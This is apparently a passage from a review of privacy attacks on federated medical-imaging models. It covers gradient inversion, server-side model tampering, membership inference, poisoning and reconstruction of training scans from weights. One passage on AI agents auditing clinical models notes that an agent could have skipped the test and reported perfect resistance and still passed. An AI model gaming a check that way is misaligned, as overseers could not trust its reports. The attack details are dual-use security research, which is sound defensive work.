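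This problem is more serious with a generator, which can produce a sharp, convincing scan even when the update contains little information. The attacker may not be able to tell which details belong to the patient and which the generator supplied. In a related experiment, Valadi and colleagues started their search from a partly hidden copy of the real image. For the networks that resisted the attack, the final image was only as good as the starting point, so the update had added little. This doesn't refute the GradInvDiff results, because the experiment didn't test real generators and its images were only 32 pixels wide.

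Wang and colleagues also found that adding a small amount of random noise to each update barely reduced the quality of the rebuilt images. When a reviewer doubted that they had used a meaningful privacy setting, they replied that they had not applied the full method of differential privacy. The result therefore shows only that a little noise is not enough to prevent scans from being rebuilt.

### A server that changes the model

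A dishonest server can also alter the network before training so that images which would normally blend together in the update come out separately. *MedLeak* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with five simulated hospitals that trained networks to classify chest X-rays and brain MRI scans. The server added layers to the model, and the hospitals trained it as usual and sent back their updates.

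At 224 × 224 pixels, the attack recovered about 95% of the images when the targeted hospital had used 100, and about 80% when it had used 500. An image counted as recovered if its SSIM was at least 0.9, and most were visually indistinguishable from the originals. The calculation took less than ten seconds. It needed no search because it used the same kind of division as the two-pixel example.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues at Virginia Tech, Children's National Hospital and George Washington University ran this experiment with secure aggregation, so the server could see only the sum of the hospitals' updates. This didn't protect the hospitals, because the server had also altered the models of all but one of them so that they contributed nothing to the sum, which left only the remaining hospital's update.

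Whether such an attack would work in practice depends on what the hospitals check. With software such as OpenFL, a hospital's IT staff can review the code before training, so the attacker would have to get the extra layers past them. A hospital that accepts whatever network the server sends has no such protection. In radiotherapy projects, a partner hospital with a reputation to lose often runs the server, but someone who breaks into the server could also tamper with the model.

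The studies disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about the attacker and the update:

| Study | Attacker | Images behind each update | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatamizadeh and colleagues | Honest-but-curious server with a generic X-ray | 1 to 512 chest X-rays | Recognisable only from the hospital with one image |
| Valadi and colleagues, modern classifiers | Honest-but-curious server, no image generator | 1 or 2 photographs | Coarse shapes from one of five networks; nothing recognisable from two images |
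| Wang and colleagues | Honest-but-curious server with an image generator | 1, 4 or 8 medical images | Good for small CT slices; weaker for larger batches |
| Shi, Zhang and colleagues | Server that alters the model | 100 to 500 X-rays or MRI slices | About 80% to 96% of images recovered |

Like the server, another participant can try to reconstruct a hospital's images, as Wilson shows in *Federated Learning Nodes Can Reconstruct Peers' Image Data*. This is easiest with only two partners, because each can usually work out the other's update.

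### What carries over to 3D outlining

All four studies in the table attacked networks that classify or detect things in 2D images. A network for radiotherapy takes in a block of a 3D scan and labels every voxel. Few studies have tested attacks on such networks directly.

Ziller, Usynin and colleagues reported the first successful inversion of a segmentation network in *Differentially private federated deep learning for multi-site medical image segmentation* (2021). They simulated three hospitals that trained four U-Net-like networks to outline the liver on CT. For some of the networks, they rebuilt the input image in full from an unprotected update. They published examples of the rebuilt images but no similarity scores or success rate, so it's hard to judge how often the attack worked.

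The attacker in that experiment also had the image's real liver outline. A random outline was sometimes enough for the simpler networks, but the attack on the others failed without the real one. Ziller and colleagues attribute this to network size, yet MoNet, which needed the real outline, was by far the smallest network, with 390,000 weights compared with 6.6 to 18.3 million for the rest. MoNet does a lot of calculation for its size, so complexity may matter more than the number of weights.

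In *Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning*, Jiang, Ma and Yang (2025) included a network that outlines the prostate on MRI. Its input was three neighbouring slices stacked together, far less than a full 3D scan. They too assumed that the attacker had the outlines, and they knew of no method for recovering them from updates.

*Client Security Alone Fails in Federated Learning* (2025) describes attacks on 2D and 3D medical data, but it assumes a malicious server. Researchers have also attacked a federated model that converts MRI to CT for radiotherapy, which is a different task from contouring. The evidence therefore doesn't cover the setting of most contouring projects, which would have an honest server, a 3D segmentation network and updates from many training steps. Some features of these networks suggest that inversion would be difficult, but none proves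 it.

#### Outlines are harder to guess than diagnoses

An attacker also needs a candidate image's label to calculate the update that the image would produce. For a classifier, the label is one of a few categories, and an attacker can often work it out from the update or try every category. For a segmentation network, the label is an outline with a value for every voxel. An attacker who doesn't have the outline must search for it and the image together, and a mistake in one can hide a mistake in the other.

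An attacker who has the outline already knows the size, shape and position of an organ or tumour, and could tell that a kidney is missing without the scan. Experiments that supply the real outline therefore overstate what an attacker could learn from the update alone.

#### One update mixes thousands of patches

3D scans are usually too large to process at once, so nnU-Net trains on random blocks of each scan, called patches. By default, an epoch is 250 batches. If Ding and colleagues kept this setting and used batches of two, the five epochs between exchanges comprised 1,250 training steps on 2,500 patches. Heidelberg had 49 training scans, so each scan would have supplied about 51 patches, many of them overlapping. nnU-Net also rotates, resizes and brightens patches at random, so the network hardly ever trains on exactly the same patch twice.

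To match such an update exactly, an attacker would have to repeat the hospital's training for every candidate. Valadi and colleagues say a typical attack takes about 10,000 rounds of adjustment. Five epochs took about 14 minutes in Heidelberg, so 10,000 repetitions on similar equipment would take about 97 days, and the attacker would still have to guess which patches the hospital used and in what order. Treating the update as a single step would be far quicker but much less accurate.

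Larger images are also harder to rebuild from an update of the same size. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so an update contains more than 200 numbers for every pixel of a 224 × 224 X-ray. The brain tumour network that Li and colleagues used in 2019 had only about one weight for every five voxels of input, so an attacker would have to fill in the rest from general knowledge of what brains look like. But many current networks are much larger, so hospitals can't rely on an update having too few numbers to rebuild a scan.

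These arguments are weakest for a hospital with very few scans, like the smallest centres in the simulated Parkinson's disease network. An update from such a centre repeatedly mixes patches from the same few patients. It is closer to an update computed from the single X-ray that leaked than to one from a hospital with hundreds of images, although nobody has shown how much closer. Projects on rare cancers are the most likely to include such centres.

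#### Instance normalisation keeps fewer statistics

nnU-Net normally uses instance normalisation instead of batch normalisation. It rescales each patch using only that patch's own average and spread, and it doesn't store running averages. The server therefore doesn't receive the statistics that make attacks on batch normalisation more accurate.

Instance normalisation also depends on the current image, and this dependence generally made inversion harder in experiments by Valadi and colleagues. They didn't test instance normalisation by name, but batch normalisation does the same calculation during training when a batch contains only one image, and two of their object detectors resisted the attack under those conditions. nnU-Net's layers also normalise after the main calculation, as do those in the version of ResNet-18 that resisted the attack.

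This evidence is encouraging but indirect. Swin-T also rescales each image using its own values, and it leaked. Ziller and colleagues converted batch normalisation into a form of instance normalisation when they trained with added noise, because the noise would not have protected the stored averages. Their attack then recovered nothing useful, but the noise is enough to explain that, so the result is only weak evidence about instance normalisation by itself.

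### Radiology reports leak in a different way

Some hospitals want to train language models together on radiology reports, and the text of those reports might also be rebuilt from the updates. Parampottupadam, Martínez Mora and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports*, simulated six hospitals training a small language model on public, de-identified reports and discharge summaries. The researchers split the text into sequences of 32 tokens (words or parts of words). An attack using the updates recovered between 27% and 75% of the sequences exactly.

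Batch size made the largest difference. For discharge summaries, the attack recovered 65% to 70% of the sequences in batches of 64, but only 27% to 29% in batches of 256. A report usually contains 5 to 40 sequences, so an attacker would often get fragments of it, and a single fragment can reveal a diagnosis.

Small errors in a reconstructed image remain as noise or blur, but an attacker can often correct small errors in reconstructed text. A language model has a fixed list of tokens, each with its own set of numbers, so the attacker only needs to find the entry nearest to the reconstructed numbers. Medical language can make this harder. *Position-Enhanced Gradient Attack (PEGA) on Medical Language Models* reports that existing attacks worked less well on clinical notes because of the notes' specialised vocabulary and loose structure, and introduces a stronger attack.

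The high recovery rates for reports come from what Parampottupadam and colleagues present as a worst case, in which the server alters the model and the hospitals use no protection. These rates don't show that text is generally less safe than scans. MedLeak, the closest comparison for images, recovered a larger share of the X-rays and MRI slices, even with secure aggregation. In the text study, the server's additions made the model about 1.4% larger, so a hospital that compared the model it received with the agreed design would have noticed them.

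## Can someone tell that a patient's scan was used in training?

An attacker who already has a patient's scan can sometimes tell whether a hospital used it to train a model. Researchers call this membership inference. A single hospital's update, which the server normally sees, gives especially direct evidence. In a 2026 test on a simulated radiotherapy federation, an attack separated training scans from others almost perfectly, but part of its success may have come from detecting which hospital a scan came from. Attacks on finished models range from slightly better than guessing to more than 90% accurate. Most of these tests measure whether an attacker can identify a single training image, not whether a patient took part.

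### Outputs, weights and updates

A model usually fits the scans it trained on better than scans it has never seen, because part of the improvement from training doesn't carry over to other patients. In the simplest attack, the attacker runs the model on a scan, measures the mismatch (the loss) between its output and the doctor's outline, and concludes that the scan was used in training if the loss is below a threshold. This conclusion is sometimes wrong because some scans are easy to outline whether or not the model trained on them.

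Attackers often choose the threshold by training a stand-in, called a shadow model, on similar data of their own. They know which records went into the shadow model, so they can measure how it behaves on members and non-members, then apply the resulting threshold to the real model.

A clinic that buys a contouring product may see only its outputs. Someone with the finished weights can also inspect the values inside the network and calculate gradients for any candidate scan. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2024) points out that in a federation, the server and the other participants see every successive version of the model. They can therefore also follow how the loss on a scan changes from round to round.

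An update adds a different kind of evidence, because it points in the direction in which a hospital's records pushed the weights. The attacker calculates the step that a candidate scan would have caused and compares the two directions, usually with cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The result is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose a network has only two weights and a hospital trains it on two scans. One scan moves the weights by (−0.3, 0.1) and the other by (0.1, 0.4), so the update is (−0.2, 0.5). The second scan's step has a similarity of 0.81 with the update. A scan that was not used in training, and would have moved the weights by (0.4, 0.1), has a similarity of −0.14. In a network with millions of weights, two unrelated directions almost always have a similarity close to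 0, so even a small similarity stands out.

### A federation that turns MRI into CT

Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026), in *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, used this kind of evidence to attack their own radiotherapy system. The system converts an MRI scan of the head into a synthetic CT scan. Planners need CT because it shows how strongly tissue absorbs radiation, and a synthetic one spares the patient a second scan.

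The study used paired MRI and CT scans of 102 patients from five centres. Centres A to D had 15, 14, 21 and 29 patients and trained the model in a simulated federation. Centre E had 23 patients and was used only for testing. The model was a 2D U-Net with about 27 million weights. In each of 20 rounds, every training centre trained for one epoch in batches of eight slices, and the server averaged the results.

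#### Rebuilding the MRI scans

The researchers first used gradient inversion to try to rebuild MRI slices from updates. They made this easier for the attacker by using one slice per batch instead of eight. After 30,000 adjustments, with no visible improvement after the first 15,000, the rebuilt slices showed only coarse anatomy and had a structural similarity (SSIM) of about 0.16.

Even the coarse shape may exaggerate how much leaked, because the attack searched only inside a mask of the patient's anatomy, which supplied part of the outline. But the researchers used an early method without an image generator, so a stronger attack might recover more. They attribute the failure partly to batch normalisation and partly to batches that mix several patients, though the second explanation can't apply to this experiment because it used one slice at a time.

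#### Detecting membership

In the membership test, the attacker was the server, which had each centre's update, the current shared model, and the original MRI and CT scans of every candidate. Raggio and colleagues describe this as an upper bound on what an attacker could do.

The method, called FedMIA, compares a candidate with all four centres' updates, which gives four similarity scores. To test whether the candidate belonged to centre A, the attacker treats the scores from B, C and D as examples of how a non-member scores. The attacker removes any unusually high scores from these, fits a bell curve to the rest, and finds where centre A's score falls on it. If the other centres' scores average 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.01, a score of 0.04 for centre A is two standard deviations above the average. That is higher than 97.7% of the distribution, so the method gives a membership probability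 of 0.977.

In the final training round, the AUC for identifying which scans were used in training was between 0.92 and 0.99 at the four centres. The system seemed to reveal membership almost perfectly, even though gradient inversion had recovered only blurred shapes from it. A failed reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an update is private.

The researchers then turned on secure aggregation, which hides the individual updates. The AUC fell to 0.23, 0.46, 0.56 and 0.54 at centres A to D, and the synthetic CT scans were about as accurate as before. Raggio and colleagues call these AUCs near random, which is fair for three of the centres, but an attacker who reversed every verdict at centre A would have an AUC of 0.77. They don't report confidence intervals or how many candidates they tested, so the 0.23 could be a chance result or a sign that some information remained.

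Secure aggregation also leaves the averaged model visible. An attacker can still run that model on a candidate scan and measure the loss.

#### A hospital that sends bad data

A server without access to individual updates can't check them. Raggio and colleagues tested the effect of data poisoning, in which one centre trains on corrupted images. They mixed random noise into that centre's MRI and CT scans, at 10%, 50% or 100%.

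As a defence, they replaced the average with the median, taken separately for each weight. If four centres return 0.40, 0.42, 0.45 and 9.0 for one weight, the average is 2.57 and the median is 0.435. The table gives the average error, in Hounsfield units, of the synthetic CT scans at centre E, which took no part in training. On this scale, air is about −1,000 and water is 0. Without poisoning, the error was 107 with averaging and 109 with the median.

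| Poisoned centre | 10% noise, average | 10% noise, median | 50% noise, average | 50% noise, median | 100% noise, average | 100% noise, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (15 patients) | 111 | 111 | 122 | 116 | 192 | 115 |
| B (14 patients) | 104 | 108 | 117 | 115 | 223 | 111 |
| C (21 patients) | 119 | 109 | 180 | 119 | 624 | 124 |
| D (29 patients) | 121 | 109 | 207 | 114 | 787 | 131 |

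With averaging, pure noise from either of the two largest centres made the model useless. Taking the median instead prevented most of the damage, but when centre D sent pure noise, the error at centre C was still about 30 units above normal.

Mild poisoning could be more dangerous than severe poisoning because it may go unnoticed. Raggio and colleagues suggest that 10% noise may look like an ordinary difference between scanners. A synthetic CT scan with slightly wrong values can look anatomically normal and pass a routine check, yet still distort the dose calculation.

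Raggio and colleagues call secure aggregation and the median complementary, but they tested them separately. A server must see each hospital's update to compute a median, and ordinary secure aggregation hides those updates, so hospitals can't simply use both together.

### Did the test recognise the scan or the hospital?

The four training centres used different models of MRI scanner. An update from centre A reflects both what its scans have in common and what is particular to each one. A scan from centre A that the model never trained on could therefore match the update too.

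In the network with two weights, suppose the hospital left a third scan out of training, and that this scan would have moved the weights by (0.08, 0.42). Its similarity with the update is 0.84, higher than the 0.81 of a scan that the hospital did use.

FedMIA is especially prone to this problem because it compares the target hospital's score with scores from other hospitals. The non-members should come from the same hospital as the members to rule this out. Raggio and colleagues don't say which scans they used as non-members or report any check for the hospital of origin.

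The effect could be large. Imagine a test that recognises the hospital perfectly but knows nothing about individual scans. If a share $s$ of the non-members come from other hospitals, the test ranks all of those correctly and guesses on the rest:

$$\text{AUC} = s + \frac{1 - s}{2} = \frac{1 + s}{2}$$

This test would have an AUC of 1 if all the non-members came from other hospitals, and 0.75 if half did. For it to reach 0.92, the lowest of the four reported values, 84% of the non-members would have to come from other hospitals.

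This doesn't mean the result is wrong. Each centre trained on only about 10 to 20 patients, so each scan had a large influence on the update. The researchers also converted all the scans to the same size and rescaled the MRI brightness, which removes some of the differences between scanners. The update probably revealed both the hospital and the individual scans, but the published figures don't show how much it revealed about each. Every centre had set aside about 30% of its patients for validation and testing, so the researchers could have used those scans as non-members, although at centre B that is only about four people.

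The candidates were also batches of slices, not whole patients. Raggio and colleagues say that training batches contain slices from several patients. If the candidate batches did too, a positive result wouldn't identify which patient had taken part.

#### A test with controls

In *Scalable next-scale autoregression for medical image generation across anatomical regions*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) controlled for differences between data sources. They built MedVAR, a model that generates CT and MRI slices, and trained it on 438,905 slices pooled from 40 datasets. The attacker had the model's weights and measured how much probability the model assigned to each candidate slice.

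The researchers paired every training slice with an unused slice from the same case at a nearby position in the body, so both groups came from the same scanners and hospitals. They also trained two classifiers that never used MedVAR. One received only facts such as the dataset, the organ and the slice position, and the other received only a coarse 16 × 16 version of the image. If either had distinguished training slices from unused ones, something other than MedVAR's memorization would have explained the result, but both stayed close to chance.

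With these controls, the best attack had an AUC of 0.607. At a setting that wrongly flags 1% of non-members, it found 3.54% of the members.

This is far below 0.92, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because MedVAR trained on many more images and its attacker saw no hospital's update. The pairing probably also lowered the score. MedVAR had trained on neighbouring slices from the same scan, so the unused slice closely resembled its training data. An attacker might do better at telling this patient from one whose scans weren't used in training.

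### Models that draw outlines

The first membership tests on segmentation used photographs of streets. *Segmentations-Leak* (He, Rahimian and colleagues, 2019) attacked networks that label every pixel as road, car and so on. One pixel reveals very little about whether a photograph was used in training, so the researchers trained a classifier on maps of the loss across patches of the photograph and averaged its predictions.

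Patches from the middle of a road gave the attacker almost no information, because the network labels them well in any photograph. Leaving out such easy patches improved the attack. For the same reason, the edges of organs would probably be more revealing than their interiors in a contouring model.

The AUC was 0.87 when the shadow model had the same design and data source as the target. It reached 0.95 in another experiment, where the attacker knew neither the target's design nor its data. Giving users only the final labels, without the network's probabilities, did little to prevent the attack.

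*Membership Inference Attacks Against Semantic Segmentation Models* (Chobola, Usynin and Kaissis, 2022) tested three attacks on U-Nets trained on 500 images to outline the liver. Half of the images the attacks had to classify had been used in training, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

- An attacker who saw only the predicted outline was right at most 62.3% of the time.
- An attacker who compared the loss with a threshold was right up to 80.6% of the time.
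- An attacker who gave a classifier both the predicted outline and the doctor's outline was right up to 85.7% of the time.

The attacks worked best when the shadow model had the same design as the target. With a different design, the third attack's accuracy ranged from 61.1% to 76.6%. A partner in a federation always knows the target's design. Against networks trained on 300 images to outline polyps, the third attack was right 93.3% of the time.

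The liver model had hardly overfitted by ordinary standards, since its average Dice score was only 0.024 higher on training images than on new ones. When the researchers increased the training set from 500 images to 900, this gap shrank to 0.017 and the attack's accuracy fell from 85.7% to 65.2%. Longer training raised the accuracy of the threshold attack, from 54.3% at 40 epochs to 88.7% at 100. Small datasets and long training are both common in projects on rare cancers.

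Some ordinary training choices reduced the leak. Training on random crops, each a quarter of the image's area, lowered the third attack's accuracy to 55.3% but also made the outlines worse. nnU-Net's random patches may give contouring models some protection, but nnU-Net usually trains for much longer, and nobody has shown that the patches offset the effect of the longer training. Adding noise during training reduced the attack's accuracy to the level of guessing but badly damaged the outlines. Training a second model on the first one's outlines of other images also nearly stopped the attack, with little loss in the outlines' accuracy.

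Chobola and colleagues also let the attacker slip marked images into the training data. This didn't make membership easier to detect than in the best attack without marked images.

*Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Medical Image Segmentation Using Latent Transform Networks* (Bello, Jabbar and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid the problem by not exchanging weights. Each hospital instead sends scrambled features of its images and outlines to a server. The researchers report strong resistance to membership tests, but the server can unscramble the features, and their analysis excludes a malicious server. They describe the protection as specific to the attacks they tried, not as a formal guarantee.

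### One scan or one patient?

Chobola and colleagues split their images at random without keeping each patient's images together, so one slice of a liver could be used in training and the next slice of the same liver left out. In MedVAR, He, Zhao and colleagues split patients' images this way deliberately. Both studies measure whether an attacker can identify the exact images used in training, but a patient is more likely to care whether anyone can tell that any of their images were used.

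Detecting that a patient's data was used can be harder or easier than detecting that a particular scan was used. If an attacker has a different scan of the patient from the one used in training, a test for exact images may correctly return "not a member" even though the patient took part. But if the attacker has several scans of the patient, weak evidence from each can add up.

Suri, Kanani and colleagues (2022), in *Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning*, designed attacks for this situation. The attacker needs only some examples of a person's data, which may be different from the training records. The simpler attack counts how many of them have a loss at or below a threshold $\lambda$:

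$$c = \sum_{(x,\,y)} \mathbf{1}\big[\ell(x, y) \le \lambda\big]$$

If the count is high enough, the attacker concludes that the person was in the training data. A second attack also uses how the loss falls from round to round, which any participant in the federation can observe.

Suri and colleagues tested whether an attacker could tell whose handwritten characters a model was trained on. The attacks had F1 scores as high as 0.8 when the attacker knew, for as few as five other people, whether their data was used. Federated training exposed people about as much as pooling the data did. The attacks worked less well on lines from Shakespeare, where the individuals' data were nearly indistinguishable.

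Anatomy is probably closer to handwriting than to those lines, because two scans of one person share the shape of the bones and organs. Radiotherapy patients often have more than one scan, as some of the children in Utrecht and Heidelberg did. Someone with a child's diagnostic scan from another hospital might therefore be able to test whether the child's planning scan was in the training data. None of the medical studies described here tried this test, which would be the most informative one about the risk to patients.

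### What a positive result is worth

Most membership studies use about as many members as non-members. An attacker searching a hospital's records would encounter a much smaller share of members, which makes a positive result much less reliable.

Suppose a test detects 90% of members and wrongly flags 10% of non-members. This corresponds to an AUC of about 0.965 if the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, so it is in the range that Raggio and colleagues report. The attacker tests 10,000 people, of whom 1 in 100 took part:

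- Of the 100 members, the test flags 90.
- Of the 9,900 non-members, it flags 990.

Only 90 of the 1,080 people flagged took part, so a positive result is right about 8% of the time.

A positive result is still useful to the attacker, because it raises the chance that the candidate took part from 1% to 8%. It multiplies the odds by nine (the 90% detection rate divided by the 10% false alarm rate). If 1 candidate in 10 took part, a positive result is right half the time, and if 1 in 2 did, it is right 90% of the time. For the MedVAR attack, with 3.54% detection and 1% false alarms, a positive result multiplies the odds by about 3.5. If 1 candidate in 100 took part, it would be right about 3% of the time.

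The danger to a patient therefore depends on what the attacker already knows. The test adds little if the attacker knows that a child had radiotherapy for a kidney tumour at a hospital in the study, because they can already guess that the child took part. For an attacker who knows nothing about the child, positive results would mostly be false alarms. The test reveals most when the attacker suspects something specific but can't prove it, for example that a particular person was treated at one of the hospitals.

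### How much skill the tests need

Membership tests used to require someone who could write the attack and understand its statistics. AI agents can now do some of this work. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) gave three language models a trained clinical model, its patient data and written instructions for a security audit. One of the audit's four parts was a membership test with shadow models. The instructions outlined the steps of each attack in pseudocode, but the agents had to write and run the program themselves.

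Each language model made 18 attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 completed all of theirs. The older GPT-4o completed 11, and in most of its failures it ended the session before writing the report. Claude's 18 attempts cost about $12 in total, and one run through all six versions of the task took about 25 minutes. More capable models have come out since.

These success rates are weaker evidence about membership inference than they appear. The clinical models were simple and predicted from tables of 8 or 30 measurements, unlike networks that process scans. Eniolade's reference attack was right no more than 52% of the time on any of the six, so there was almost no membership leakage to find. The scoring also accepted any answer within 0.10 of the reference value, so an agent that skipped the membership test and reported perfect resistance would have passed that part every time.

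The study therefore shows that an agent can carry out a prescribed audit cheaply, but not that it can design a good one. An attacker who runs a federation's server would probably find it harder to obtain the patients' scans than to write the code. Hospitals that want to test their own federation already have the scans and can see the updates, but they would still have to choose the right non-members, meaning other patients from the same hospital whose scans were not used in training.

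## Can scans be recovered from a finished model?

An attacker who has only a finished model's weights can sometimes rebuild images from its training data. Researchers have done this with small classifiers trained on at most a few thousand images. They have barely tested the attack on 3D contouring networks trained on hundreds of scans, and haven't shown that it works on them.

The question matters to a hospital that passes its model on once, as Erlangen did to Zurich, and to anyone who publishes a model. The recipient sees only the final weights, not the update from each training round. But nobody can recall a published model, so attackers can also try methods developed after its release.

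### How the weights depend on the training images

For some classifiers, the combined result of all the training steps has a simple form. Suppose a network sorts images into two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and its output $\phi$ is positive for one class and negative for the other. If training continues long after the network classifies every training image correctly, the weights approach, apart from their overall scale,

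$$w = \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, \nabla_w \phi(x_i; w)$$

Here $x_i$ is a training image, $y_i$ is its label, and $\nabla_w \phi$ is the gradient of the output rather than the loss. $\lambda_i$ is how much the image contributes. It is positive only for the images closest to the boundary between the classes and zero for the rest. The loss hardly changes for images that the network already classifies confidently, so late in training the difficult images cause almost all of the change in the weights.

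In the simplest network, the output is a weighted sum of the pixels, and its gradient is the image itself. Take two images of two pixels each, (0.2, 0.7) in class +1 and (0.7, 0.2) in class −1, which both count 4. The finished weights are

$$4 \times (0.2,\ 0.7) - 4 \times (0.7,\ 0.2) = (-2,\ 2)$$

In 2022, Haim and colleagues used the general formula to build an attack. The attacker starts with random images, assigns half to each class, and adjusts the images and their $\lambda$ values until the formula's right-hand side matches the real weights. Unlike gradient inversion, the search needs no update, and it looks for many training images at once. *ImpMIA* (2025), a study of membership inference, reports that the attack recovered dozens of them almost pixel for pixel.

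Those experiments used small, simple networks and small images, such as 32 × 32 pixel photographs, with 500 training images in one case. According to *Training Data Reconstruction* (Runkel, Gandikota and colleagues, 2024), the attack also required a network with no bias terms, unusually small starting weights in the first layer, and training that continued until the weights settled. *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues) extended the attack to more than two classes and to convolutional networks, the family that includes the U-Net. In October 2025, *ImpMIA* still described such attacks as limited to a few thousand training images and mostly simple networks.

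### Counting equations and unknowns

Small training sets are easier to recover because each weight supplies one equation, while each image adds unknowns. For $n$ images of $d$ pixel values each, there are $n(d+1)$ unknowns, including one $\lambda$ per image. If the network has fewer weights than unknowns, the equations generally can't determine the images.

In *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*, Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct 100 colour training photographs from a model's weights. Each photograph had 3,072 values, making 307,200 in total. Reconstruction became feasible only when the number of trained weights exceeded roughly that total. With ten times as many weights as values, they recovered all 100 photographs. Most of the experiments used a network with a random first layer and trained only the second, but the method also worked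 on deeper networks.

Even with enough equations, the images cannot always be recovered. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Reconstruction*, analysed what the weights of a two-layer network determine, depending on what each neuron does with its weighted sum. If each neuron passes the sum on unchanged, the weights determine only a total over all the images. In the two-pixel example, the images (0.4, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.4) would also give the weights (−2, 2). If each neuron squares its sum, the weights determine only totals of products of pixel pairs. If each neuron cubes its sum or raises it to a higher power, the weights can determine the individual images that count, provided the network is wide enough and the images meet certain mathematical conditions.

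### Recovering photographs from a more realistic classifier

Hospitals with few images often start from a large public network instead of training one from scratch. The public network turns each image into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and the hospital trains only a small classifier on the embeddings. Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024) attacked such classifiers in *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*.

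The experiments used photographs of food, animals and plants at 224 × 224 pixels. Each main training set had 100 images, 50 per class, and most of the classifiers were more than 95% accurate on new images. The attack first recovered embeddings from the classifier's weights, then searched for an image that would produce each embedding. Many of the recovered images clearly resembled particular training photographs, though often more in content than in exact pixels.

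The embeddings made this possible by reducing the number of unknowns. Each embedding has 768 numbers, so 100 images give about 77,000 unknowns. The two-class classifier has about 385,000 weights, which provide about five equations for each unknown. Solving for the photographs directly would involve about 15 million unknowns, 39 times the number of weights.

#### Picking out the successes

This kind of attack produces far more candidates than there are training images. Oz and colleagues ran the search 50 to 100 times with different settings and got 25,000 to 50,000 candidate embeddings per classifier. For their main results, they compared the candidates with the real training embeddings and turned the 40 closest matches into images. An attacker without the originals couldn't make that comparison, and turning every candidate into an image would be too slow, since 25,000 candidates at 30 minutes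 each would take about 17 months on one graphics card.

They solved this by looking for candidates that the search found repeatedly. They grouped 25,000 candidates from one classifier into 1,000 clusters, averaged each of the 45 largest clusters, and turned only those averages into images, a step that would take less than a day. Many of these images resembled training photographs. The researchers needed the original photographs to confirm the resemblance, but not to choose the candidates.

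They also tested clustering on a network trained on 500 small photographs and counted a result as good if its structural similarity (SSIM) to a training image exceeded 0.4. Passing that threshold would be weak evidence that a medical scan had been recovered, since a generic chest X-ray scored close to 0.4 in the NVIDIA experiments without any attack.

Oz and colleagues recovered some embeddings from training sets of up to 2,000 images. The attack was less effective with larger sets and smaller classifiers, and it worked poorly on classifiers with only one layer. It didn't require unusually long training, since it started to succeed while the classifier's accuracy on new images was still improving.

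These results are most relevant to a hospital that trains a small classifier on top of a public network, for example to recognise a disease on X-rays. Contouring projects usually train all the weights of a U-Net, and Oz and colleagues left that case to future work.

### Different training sets can give the same weights

Different datasets can produce the same weights, so a dataset that reproduces a model's weights exactly may not be the one it was trained on. *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (Wynne, 2025) illustrates this with linear regression, which fits a straight line to a set of points. The points (0, 0) and (1, 1) give the line $f(x) = x$, and so do (1, 1) and (2, 2). Someone who has only the line can't tell which pair produced it. But if they also knew that the two $x$ values were 0 and 1, they could use the line to calculate both $y$ values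 exactly.

*No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proves something similar for the attack that Haim and colleagues introduced. It studies networks whose neurons output the weighted sum of their inputs when that sum is positive and zero otherwise. If two images of the same class switch on the same neurons, the equations depend only on a weighted total of the two. An attacker could therefore replace both images with a blend of them and match the weights equally well.

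One image can also be split into two. If an image (0.5, 0.5) counts 4, the images (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) can replace it and count 2 each, as long as both switch on the same neurons and stay in the same class. Any size of change within those limits works, so infinitely many training sets fit the weights. For two-layer networks, some of these sets can be arbitrarily far from the real one if the training images leave part of the space of possible images unused, for example because one corner of every scan contains only air.

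This is consistent with Iurada and colleagues' recovery of all 100 photographs. Their method searched for the correct number of images and required every image to have the same overall magnitude, which excludes many of the alternatives.

Refael and colleagues then tested how much the attacker's prior knowledge matters. They trained a network on 500 artificial data points that all lay at the same distance from zero, and started the attack at various distances from zero. Every attack found points that matched the weights about equally well, but those points were further from the real ones when the attack started at the wrong distance. They also shifted every pixel value in a set of small photographs without telling the attacker. With a shift of 0.5, half the normal brightness range, the attack recovered only vague traces of a few training images, and with a shift of 5 it recovered nothing recognisable.

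Refael and colleagues argue that longer training can make this attack less reliable, because the more exactly a network satisfies the formula, the more alternative training sets fit it. Oz and colleagues found that longer training improved their results, but their attack used starting points on a suitable scale, and so relied on some of the prior knowledge that Refael and colleagues withheld.

### What an attacker already knows about CT

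For CT, an attacker already has the knowledge withheld in these experiments, because brightness follows the standard Hounsfield scale. Refael and colleagues suggest shifting the training data by a secret amount as a defence, but anyone who runs a contouring model has to prepare new scans the same way, so a hospital can't publish a usable model without revealing the shift to its users. The researchers also acknowledge that an attacker might work out the range of the data from the model itself.

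An attacker knows much more about CT scans than their brightness scale. For example, the spine is in the middle, and the liver is normally on the patient's right. This knowledge rules out many false solutions, such as a blend of two patients, which might show two faint outlines of the spine. But knowing anatomy doesn't rule out other realistic scans, so the attacker may end up with a convincing scan of a patient who doesn't exist or wasn't in the study.

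Runkel and colleagues tested an attack that starts from realistic images. They split a collection of small photographs into two parts, trained simple classifiers on one part and started the search from photographs in the other. The search mostly returned its starting photographs, although the resulting weights were close to the real ones. When the search started from random noise, the results still looked like noise but matched the weights even better than the true training images did, so a good match did not prove that a reconstruction was correct.

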